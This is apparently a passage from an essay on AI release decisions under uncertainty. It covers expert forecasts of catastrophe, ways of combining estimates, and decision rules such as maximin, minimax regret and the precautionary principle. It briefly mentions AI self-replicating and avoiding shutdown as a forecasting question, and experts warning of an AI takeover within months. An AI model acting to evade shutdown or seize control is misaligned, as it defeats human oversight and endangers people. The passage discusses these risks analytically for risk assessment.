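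For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Half of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to the subject, so even the worried group's fall was not mainly due to argument.

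Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. The median participant on both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the two groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from the fate of other species after a more intelligent one arrived.

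The participants also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a wider set of harms. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction, a population collapse or widespread misery in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

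One sceptic thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both figures were "too damn high". The running example supports this. If the disaster would kill 4.8 billion people, limited release stops being worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.0017%, so the developer should hold back at either 1% or 25%. Experts' disagreement matters to a decision only when a break-even point lies between their estimates. This will often be the case for a single release, because the figures of 20% and 0.12% cover all AI until 2100, and the risk that one model adds in a year must be much smaller.

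Experts may also disagree because many AI specialists have never studied the arguments about risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism about AI risk.

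The evidence that reading about safety makes people more worried about AI risk is weak. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. When Field had participants read a short passage on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

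The spread of opinion has not narrowed since. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but it also mentions many sceptics.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

An expert's recommendation combines a probability with a judgement of how bad the harm would be. Suppose two experts both put p at 0.1%. The first counts every death equally and recommends general release, which scores +10,000. The second thinks a death the developer helped to cause is ten times as bad as one it failed to prevent. General release then scores 20,000 − 100,000 = −80,000 and limited release 8,000 − 10,000 = −2,000, so this expert recommends holding back. An expert who counts all deaths equally but puts p at 1% would get the same scores. A developer who hears only "hold back" can't tell whether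 the expert knows something alarming about the model or has a different view of responsibility. The developer can find out by asking for the probability and the weights separately.

Large surveys often fail to separate the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as they were. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put it at 21%, or 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

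The 21% estimate over five years shouldn't be used for p in the running example, because it covers every AI system in the world, whereas p is the risk that one release adds. It works out to about 4.6% a year, well above the 0.8% at which the example favours holding back. The estimate also counts as catastrophic any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a comparable scale to something like democracy. That treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 a life, a figure few of the experts would have chosen if asked. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and they describe the results as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Estimates for 2030 in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, and much of the difference comes from its definition of a catastrophe as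 about 800 million deaths.

The 2026 panel has similar limits. If artificial general intelligence comes this century, its median expert expects it by 2050 and its median superforecaster by 2047. The term here means AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a competitive cost. Both groups were predicting when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, so their forecasts are partly about opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's early results, needed a correction after a critic pointed out an error involving a question of this type.

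The panel also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters said yes, compared with 42% of the public. Some of that gap may reflect better information. The rest may reflect how much people mind losing a job or a habit of thinking for themselves, and experts know no more about that than anyone else. Similarly, Field found that researchers who wanted advanced AI soon were much more likely to agree that people can always turn it off than those who wanted nobody ever to build it. Either their beliefs about turning it off shaped their wishes, or the reverse.

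### Eliciting and combining estimates

Formal elicitation is designed to remove the avoidable errors. The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed for subjects such as biosecurity, has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert studies the question and answers privately. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses why they differ, which exposes misread questions and evidence that only one person knew about. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organiser combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so a senior or talkative member has less influence than in a committee. Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

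These steps do not show which expert is better. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on the risks of nuclear power, proposed a way to measure this. The experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. Cooke then scores how often the ranges contain the truth and how narrow they are. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only 9 times gets little or no weight in the final answer, however distinguished. An expert whose ranges always contain the truth only because they are enormous also gets little weight.

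Reviews of past studies by Cooke and others have mostly found that weighting experts by performance beats treating them equally, though critics have questioned the size of the gain. For p, the difficulty is choosing the test questions. One could ask experts how many hospitals suffered ransomware attacks last year, or how often trained students succeed at a laboratory procedure. But in the 2022 tournament, skill on questions with known answers had no visible connection with views on catastrophe. Cooke's weights might therefore favour an expert for a skill that hardly matters to the estimate.

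The method of combining the estimates also matters. Suppose one expert puts p at 0.05% and another at 2%. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives 1.025%. The main alternative is to average the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The first expert's odds are 1 to 1,999 and the second's are 1 to 49. The usual average for odds is the geometric mean, which here means multiplying 1,999 by 49 and taking the square root to get 313. Odds of 1 to 313 are a probability of about 0.32%. The third row of this table shows a weighted average for an organiser whose test questions strongly favoured the first expert.

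| Method | Combined p | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 1.03% | Holding back |
| Average of the odds | 0.32% | Limited release |
| Average of the probabilities, with 97% of the weight on the first expert | 0.11% | General release |

The same two opinions support all three recommendations, depending on a choice that most decision-makers would leave to a statistician.

There are good arguments for averaging the experts' probabilities and for averaging their odds. Averaging the probabilities gives an expected number of deaths halfway between 5,000 and 200,000, which is correct if one expert has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if both experts have the same picture but read the evidence with some random error. It is also convenient because the result does not depend on whether new evidence arrives before or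 after the experts' views are combined.

Each method is sensitive to a different kind of extreme opinion. If the first expert had said one in a million, the average of the odds would fall to about 0.014%, which favours general release, while the average of the probabilities would hardly move. If nine experts say 0.05% and a tenth says 10%, the average of the probabilities is about 1%, so one person's estimate determines the result. Since the disagreement over AI seems to come from different pictures of the world, there is a better case for averaging the probabilities here. But when the two methods recommend different options, the developer should know, because a single combined figure would hide the conflict.

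### AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its standing test. The test covers ordinary questions, such as where a share price will be or whether a political event will happen by a given date. In a more recent comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

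Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with 2024 forecasts by people who worked largely alone. It also suspects that the systems copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) gives this suspicion some support in *The Copier Line*, which found that when a question came with a market price, none of the 527 human and machine forecasters tested reliably beat it. No market offers a useful price on whether a particular model will help somebody kill ten million people.

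A developer also needs to forecast what will happen if it releases the system, which is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts think they have improved but still trail the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because, if the developer holds back, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast for release. This is a problem for human forecasts too. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of faster AI progress under several hypothetical conditions, and nobody can score those answers until the conditions occur.

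Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, with a 5% yearly chance of disaster if released, and the rest carry a 0.05% chance. If the developer tests every system and releases only the safe ones, a forecaster asked "how likely is a disaster, given a release?" should answer 0.05%, which seems to favour general release. But a developer who relied on that answer to skip the tests would face a chance of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.545%, at which limited release is better. The forecast only covers releases made for the usual reasons, which here include passing the tests, so it doesn't tell the developer how choosing to release would affect the risk.

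Forecasters can reduce this error by adding conditions, such as "given a release, and given that the model failed this test". An AI system can work through a thousand combinations of conditions, which no human would have time to do. To check its answers, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. Nobody can do this with a model release, so any evidence that AI forecasts the effects of a decision well will come from games and other settings that can be replayed. AI systems have also been poor at predicting AI itself. Alexander notes that, earlier in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

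### What expertise cannot settle

Suppose that the developer in the running example could halve p, from 0.1% to 0.05%, by having staff read its users' conversations. Security experts can say whether the halving is realistic. If it is, expected deaths fall by 5,000 a year. But security experts know no more than a teacher or a bus driver about whether that reduction justifies reading the private conversations of a hundred million people. Similarly, a surgeon can credibly tell a violinist that an operation carries a 3% risk of numb fingers, but surgical training doesn't show how much a career in music is worth.

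One objection is that some people do have expertise about values. Moral philosophers know the arguments, notice when someone's judgements contradict each other, and can point out a consideration that everyone else has missed. That is useful help, and a decision-maker should want it. But it is expertise in reasoning about values, and philosophers who reason equally well still disagree about what liberty is worth. No later event shows which of them was right, so there is no feedback from which an outsider could learn whom to trust. (Who should set the weights instead is a separate question.)

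A stronger objection is that facts and values can't be separated so neatly. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence they need to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A tester who declares a model "safe" has made such a decision on the developer's behalf. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. In practice, scientists still make some value judgements when they choose which harms to study and what to count as a catastrophe, but Jeffrey's advice removes the largest of them. A tester who reports that the chance of disaster is about 0.1% a year, instead of declaring the model safe to release, leaves the developer and the public free to disagree about what to do.

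### Developers' own experts

The people who know a new model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news stories, includes a report that Anthropic's seven founders sold shares worth nearly $2 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Few people could be completely impartial about a risk when so much money depends on their estimate. Even a small bias could change the recommendation. In the running example, if an insider says 0.1% when a disinterested expert with the same evidence would have said 0.14%, the recommendation changes from limited to general release.

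Financial interests do not always bias experts in the same direction. The same digest includes a warning from a member of OpenAI's board that an AI takeover of society could be months away. Such a warning seems unlikely to help sell a product, although some sceptics believe that talk of danger makes AI look powerful. Outsiders have interests too, since a safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real. Rosenberg and colleagues found the worried participants in their study through staff at the foundation that paid for it and through the wider effective altruism community.

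Developers can reply that only they have seen the failed tests, the unreleased models and the logs of how people try to misuse the current one. Their forecasts of AI's abilities have also been among the best. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated the pace of progress. What the leaders promised within six months usually arrived within 6 to 18. This record is a good reason to listen to insiders about what a model will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust them about danger, because investors welcome a company's predictions of rapid progress, right or wrong, but not a prediction that its own product will cause a disaster.

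The reply also supports sharing the evidence with other people, because insiders are valuable mostly for what they have seen. They can show test results and misuse records to outside experts who agree to keep them confidential, and those experts can then make their own estimates of p before hearing the company's. Insiders can also make predictions that outsiders can check within months, such as how many users will get past the model's safeguards after a limited release. If the company's estimate is still much lower than everyone else's after that, the company should have to say which evidence explains the difference.

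## How should one choose when the probabilities cannot be pinned down?

If one expert puts the yearly chance of disaster, p, at 0.05% and another puts it at 2%, the developer in the running example can reach any of the three recommendations, depending on how it averages the two estimates. It could instead assume only that p lies between them. As p rises from 0.05% to 2%, the expected score falls from +15,000 to −180,000 for general release and from +7,500 to −12,000 for limited release, while holding back stays at 0. These ranges overlap, so the developer needs a further rule to choose between the options.

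### Imprecise probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities used in place of a single number, because the evidence may be too thin to support anything more exact. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that thinking harder does not make up for missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. In the running example, the members disagree about p but agree that limited release is a tenth as dangerous as general release.

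Someone who looks only at the ranges will miss agreements of this kind. Suppose a new filter would cut the danger of general release by 10% with no drawbacks. The scores for filtered release run from +15,500 to −160,000, which overlaps almost entirely with the range for unfiltered release. But the filter improves the score at every value of p, so the whole committee prefers it.

The best-known evidence that people don't always assign a single probability to each outcome comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for a correct bet on either red or black, most people choose red. Offered a choice between a bet that wins on black or yellow and one that wins on red or yellow, most choose black or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies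 that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins either way.

These people seem to be avoiding bets whose chances they don't know. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Someone who values each bet at its lowest expected winnings would put red at about $33, black at $0, red or yellow at $33, and black or yellow at $67, which fits both choices. But people may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. Some later experiments also found the pattern less often than Ellsberg's readers had assumed.

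A medical case shows why the pattern might be reasonable as well as common. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, imagines a doctor who thinks that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. Every test supports that figure for the first patient, but the second patient's tests contradict each other, so two thirds is only the doctor's best guess. Expected utility theory requires the same treatment for both, but being more careful with the second does not seem foolish.

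Bayesians hold that a rational person has a single probability for every event. They reply that the developer cannot avoid having one, because any choice it makes implies that p is on one side or the other of the break-even points. They conclude that it might as well choose the number openly.

This is a good reason to check what a choice implies, but it does not show that the developer believes the number. The philosopher Mark Kaplan observed that having to name a probability, such as 0.8, does not give someone a reason for choosing that one. Being undecided also leads to different behaviour from being indifferent. Someone who thought general and limited release exactly equal would switch to whichever one saved ten more lives, but someone who is undecided because p could be 0.05% or 2% would not, since general release is better by 7,500 lives at one end of that range and worse by 168,000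 at the other.

Keeping a range of probabilities also doesn't expose anyone to the sure losses that Ramsey and de Finetti warned about, because their argument assumes that people will buy and sell a bet at the same price. Hill describes an urn of 100 balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white, and a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black. A careful person might buy the ticket for up to $100,000 and sell it for no less than $800,000, and nobody can exploit those prices.

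A Bayesian might spread belief evenly over the range and use the average, but the average depends on what "evenly" means. If every value of p gets equal weight, the average is about 1.03% and the developer should hold back. If every doubling gets equal weight, so that the range from 0.05% to 0.1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 2%, the average is about 0.53% and limited release is best. The evidence does not favour either method.

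### Five rules and three answers

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for choosing when a probability is given as a range. The main ones are below, with their results for the running example. An option's regret at a given p is the highest expected score available at that p minus the option's own expected score.

| Rule | Which options it permits | Result for p from 0.05% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
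| Single estimate | The option with the highest score at one chosen p | General release, if the estimate is 0.1% |
| Maximin | The option whose lowest score across the range is highest | Holding back |
| Minimax regret | The option whose largest regret across the range is smallest | Limited release |
| E-admissibility | Any option that has the highest score at some p in the range | All three |
| Maximality | Any option, unless one particular alternative beats it at every p in the range | All three |

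The arithmetic needs only a few values of p, because the lowest scores and the largest regrets all occur at the ends of the range:

| | General release | Limited release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at p = 0.05% | +15,000 | +7,500 | 0 |
| Score at p = 0.1% | +10,000 | +7,000 | 0 |
| Score at p = 2% | −180,000 | −12,000 | 0 |
| Lowest score | −180,000 | −12,000 | 0 |
| Regret at p = 0.05% | 0 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
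| Regret at p = 2% | 180,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 180,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Where it is the best option | 0.05% to 0.13% | 0.13% to 0.8% | 0.8% to 2% |

E-admissibility and maximality give the same result here, but they would differ if vetting users only halved the danger. Limited release would then never be the best option, so E-admissibility would exclude it. Maximality would still permit it, because neither alternative is better across the whole range of p. Limited release beats holding back when p is below 0.16% and beats general release when p is above 0.24%.

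Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2025), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose ranking one option above another only if it has both a better worst case and a better best case. This rule ranks more pairs of options than maximality, which requires unanimous agreement. But it cannot rank any two of these three options, because in each pair the option with the better best case also has the worse worst case.

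### How each rule can go wrong

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is. This is most obvious in the rule's original form, which considers only outcomes, not probabilities. In a year with a disaster, general release scores 20,000 − 10,000,000 = −9,980,000 and limited release scores 8,000 − 10,000,000 = −9,992,000. The rule therefore ranks general release above limited release, even though limited release makes the disaster ten times less likely.

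The version in the table, which compares expected scores, avoids that mistake but makes a related one. Both releases get worse as p rises, so a developer who uses maximin acts as if p were certainly 2%. A range from 1.9% to 2% leads to the same choice as a range from 0.05% to 2%, although the wider range includes values at which general release saves 15,000 lives a year.

Defenders reply that people can leave far-fetched values out of the range, or soften the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to soften it. The first takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected scores. In the running example, the developer should hold back if the best case gets less than about 62% of the weight, choose limited release if it gets between 62% and 96%, and choose general release if it gets more than 96%. The second averages each option's expected score at the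 best estimate of p with its worst expected score, and weights the former by the developer's confidence in that estimate. With a best estimate of 0.1%, the developer would need to be more than 98% confident to choose general release. Both methods give a definite answer only after the developer picks a weight, and the developer has no more evidence for the weight than for p.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1951, is less one-sided because it also counts the lives lost by failing to release a safe system. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also hold back and pay for pandemic defences with money meant for hospitals. If p is 2%, other systems are probably dangerous too, so the defences save 4,000 lives a year on balance. If p is 0.05% they cost 2,000, and their score rises steadily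 in between. The largest regrets are now:

| | General release | Limited release | Holding back | Holding back and paying for defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret at p = 0.05% | 0 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 17,000 |
| Regret at p = 2% | 184,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 184,000 | 16,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 |

The rule rejects the new option, but it now selects holding back instead of limited release. Anyone who controls the list of options could use this to steer the decision. One reply is that the new option is relevant, because it shows how much better the developer could do if p turned out to be high. That explains why regret changes, but it is still odd that the option of paying for defences counts in favour of holding back without them. A more practical reply is to settle the list of serious options before calculating regrets.

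The choice can also depend on where the range ends. Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that imprecise probabilities are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as precise ones. If the upper end were 2.5% instead of 2%, the largest regret for limited release would be 17,000 and minimax regret would select holding back, even with the original three options. Maximin is less sensitive in this case, because it selects holding back for any upper end above 0.8%. A developer can at least test whether a small change at either end alters the choice, and should not put much trust in the recommendation if it does.

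Permissive rules, such as E-admissibility and maximality, avoid false precision but often leave the choice open. They can also permit a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But someone who puts the chance of rain anywhere from 10% to 80% values bet A at between −$5 and +$12.50 and bet B at between −$7.50 and +$10. A permissive rule allows them to refuse each bet, and so to refuse both.

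The developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it chooses limited release on Monday and sets up an office to vet users, at a cost equivalent to 100 lives. On Tuesday, with no new evidence, it switches to general release. A permissive rule allows both choices, but the result is worse, by the equivalent of 100 lives, than if the developer had chosen general release on Monday, whatever the value of p.

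Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One could always use the midpoint of the range, but then the range serves no purpose, because evidence too vague to fix a probability would still fix an exact price for every bet. One could narrow the range after each choice to fit that choice, but choosing to put on a raincoat gives one no evidence that it will rain. One could also plan to take bet B after refusing bet A. Elga replies that for someone who cares only about money, bet B has the same payoffs whether or not they refused bet A, so a past plan gives them no reason to treat it differently. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities.

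Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that these assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points to a rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has accepted this in a published correction. But that rule has odd results in other cases. Elga's argument may also prove too much, because the same reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. A person who cannot rank two careers may also make a sequence of choices that is worse than another they could have made.

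A developer can avoid this problem fairly simply by comparing whole plans at the start and then keeping to the one it chooses unless it learns something new. At that point, taking both bets beats refusing both at every probability. Elga's objection to planning concerns a person who cares only about money, but a company or a government also has reason to keep to its plans because hospitals and regulators rely on them.

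### The precautionary principle

Environmental law deals with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle, whose versions differ greatly in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it would not help the developer choose between limited release and holding back. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. As a choice rule, it forbids both general and limited release until somebody shows that they are safe.

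The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a strong principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. If a regulator delays a new drug to check its safety, patients who needed the drug may die. In the running example, holding back the system gives up the 20,000 lives a year it would have saved, so a principle that forbids any serious threat to health should forbid this too. Sunstein argued that the principle still seems to give clear advice because people notice only some of the risks, often those of the new technology.

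In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner restricts the precautionary principle to cases in which it is reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Gardiner borrows three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that no one can invoke the principle against imaginary ones.

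The running example fails the second condition, because no one should care little about saving 20,000 lives a year. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, and it provides no reason for or against release. It would apply to a system that carried the same danger but only made amusing videos. Even then, someone could object that a range from 0.05% to 2% is much more information than having no reliable probabilities.

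In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel instead requires precautions to be proportionate. A version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the one that sacrifices the least. Suppose the developer's version forbids any option with at least a 0.5% yearly chance of killing a million people. General release may exceed that limit, since p could be 2%. The principle forbids neither limited release, which would carry at most a 0.2% chance, nor holding back, which would give up far fewer than a million lives a year. Limited release is the better precaution because it gives up 12,000 lives a year, while holding back gives up 20,000.

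These restrictions answer Sunstein's objection, but the result depends heavily on the limit and the period. With a limit of 0.1%, the principle would forbid limited release as well. If it counted deaths over fifty years, holding back would result in a million deaths and might itself be forbidden. Somebody has to choose both, and "precaution" is not a reason for choosing one value over another.

### Matching confidence to the stakes

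A single range does not distinguish between the values inside it, although people are usually surer of some limits than of others. The developer might guess that p is 0.1%, be fairly sure that it is below 0.5%, and be almost certain that it is below 2%. Hill proposes keeping all of these judgements as nested ranges and requiring more confidence in a range before relying on it when the stakes are higher. The developer then applies an ordinary rule, such as maximin, to the chosen range.

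| Confidence required | Range for p | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Low: a best guess will do | 0.1% | General release |
| Medium | 0.07% to 0.5% | Limited release |
| High | 0.05% to 2% | Holding back |

One can think of the ranges as the opinions of larger and larger groups. A claim that only the leading scientists in a field agree on may be good enough for a minor decision, while a major decision should rest on claims the whole profession accepts.

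Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, tests the idea with an urn of black and white balls from which someone has seen 15 draws, nine of them black. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is worth taking if the chance of black is above 40%, and the draws give some support for that. A second bet, at the same odds, wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. If each dollar is worth as much as the last, expected utility theory requires the same answer to both. Hill thinks a reasonable person could take the small bet and remain undecided about the large one, and that the same goes for a new technology with promising but inconclusive results.

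Someone who is undecided may still have to act. Hill distinguishes a government that bases its climate policy only on firmly established science from an entrepreneur who follows a hunch. In the running example, the government's strategy leads to holding back and the entrepreneur's to general release. Hill's maxim does not settle which strategy to follow, but most people would want a firmer basis than a hunch for a decision that could kill ten million people.

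The proposal is attractive partly because it fits Richard Jeffrey's advice that experts should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Experts would also report how confident they are in those probabilities, and the people responsible would decide how much confidence the decision requires. Climate scientists already report their findings in roughly this form. Hill (2025) notes in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* that their best estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C. They have high confidence that it is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. No comparable set of ranges exists for AI.

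The proposal also needs a measure of the stakes, and Hill lists several candidates. If the measure is the worst possible loss, every system that might help somebody make a pathogen requires the highest level of confidence. The developer would then always use the widest range, and with maximin would again act as if p were 2%.

### Testing options across many futures

In robust decision making, analysts test options against many possible futures before anyone judges how likely those futures are. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the method in the early 2000s, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for droughts. The analysts first list the options and the uncertain factors. They run each option through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they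 revise the options to remove the worst failures and repeat the test. At the end, the decision-makers judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

A small version works for the running example. Say that an option fails if it costs more lives than it saves. General release fails whenever p is above 0.2%. For limited release, the result also depends on how much of the danger remains after vetting, which the example has so far fixed at a tenth:

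| Share of the danger that remains | Limited release fails when p is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 2% |

This table suggests a way to improve limited release. If better vetting reduced the remaining share of the danger to 4%, limited release would not fail at any p in the range. If the stricter checks also turned away some hospitals, so that the system saved 5,000 lives a year instead of 8,000, the share would have to fall to 2.5%. This gives the developer a target for its security staff without requiring agreement on a value for p. Avoiding failure is a modest standard, however, since at p = 0.05% general release would still save about twice as many lives as limited release.

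Nobody seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for the release of a frontier model, so it is unclear how well the method would work. Water planners have decades of rainfall records and tested models of rivers. An AI developer would have to invent most of its model. In NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a US government agency judged that AI models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open weights added more risk than benefit. It listed scenario planning and plans with fixed dates for reconsideration among the ways to cope, but did not apply them to a particular release. (How to use what one learns between those dates is a separate question.)

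### Cluelessness about remote effects

The scores in the running example cover a single year. A release could also change which countries lead in science, how much people depend on machines, or who is born, with effects that last for centuries. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks whether our ignorance of such effects leaves us unable to say which of two actions is better.

Some of this ignorance is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and what those children do will matter far more than the help did. Greaves shows that such effects are unlikely to cancel out in reality, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero. But before acting, we have no reason to think any given effect is more likely to follow from helping than from walking past, so these effects add nothing to the difference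 in expected value between the two. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* gives three conditions for it: there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, there are reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Releasing a powerful AI system seems to meet all three. It could speed up science for generations, or it could leave people permanently dependent on systems they don't understand.

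An argument from these conditions to the conclusion that nobody can say whether release is better than holding back needs several premises:

1. One option is better than another only if its expected consequences are better, counting all of them, however remote.
2. Release has remote effects that could systematically be good or bad.
3. The evidence does not settle how to weigh these effects, so the reasonable probabilities include some that favour release and some that favour holding back.
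4. The remote effects are large enough to outweigh the near ones.
5. One option is better than another only if every reasonable probability favours it.

If all five are true, no verdict can be justified, even one based entirely on this year's deaths. Suppose everyone knew that p was 0.05%, so that general release beat holding back by 15,000 lives. If the remote effects could be worth anything from −100,000 to +100,000 lives, the total would range from −85,000 to +115,000, and neither option would be better. This result gives no more reason to hold back than to release.

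People have attacked different premises. Anyone who agrees with Elga that probabilities should be precise will reject the third, and an Effective Altruism Forum post from July 2026, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses a similar argument for that reason. Precise probabilities restore a verdict, but it rests on a precise guess about the next few centuries. A participant in another forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, remarks that similar arguments would apply to a person's own interests, yet nobody concludes that they may as well walk into the road without looking. The comparison is a fair warning against giving up too easily, but being hit by a car obviously affects the rest of one's life, while a release has no such obvious effect on the distant future. On the other side, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's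 distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

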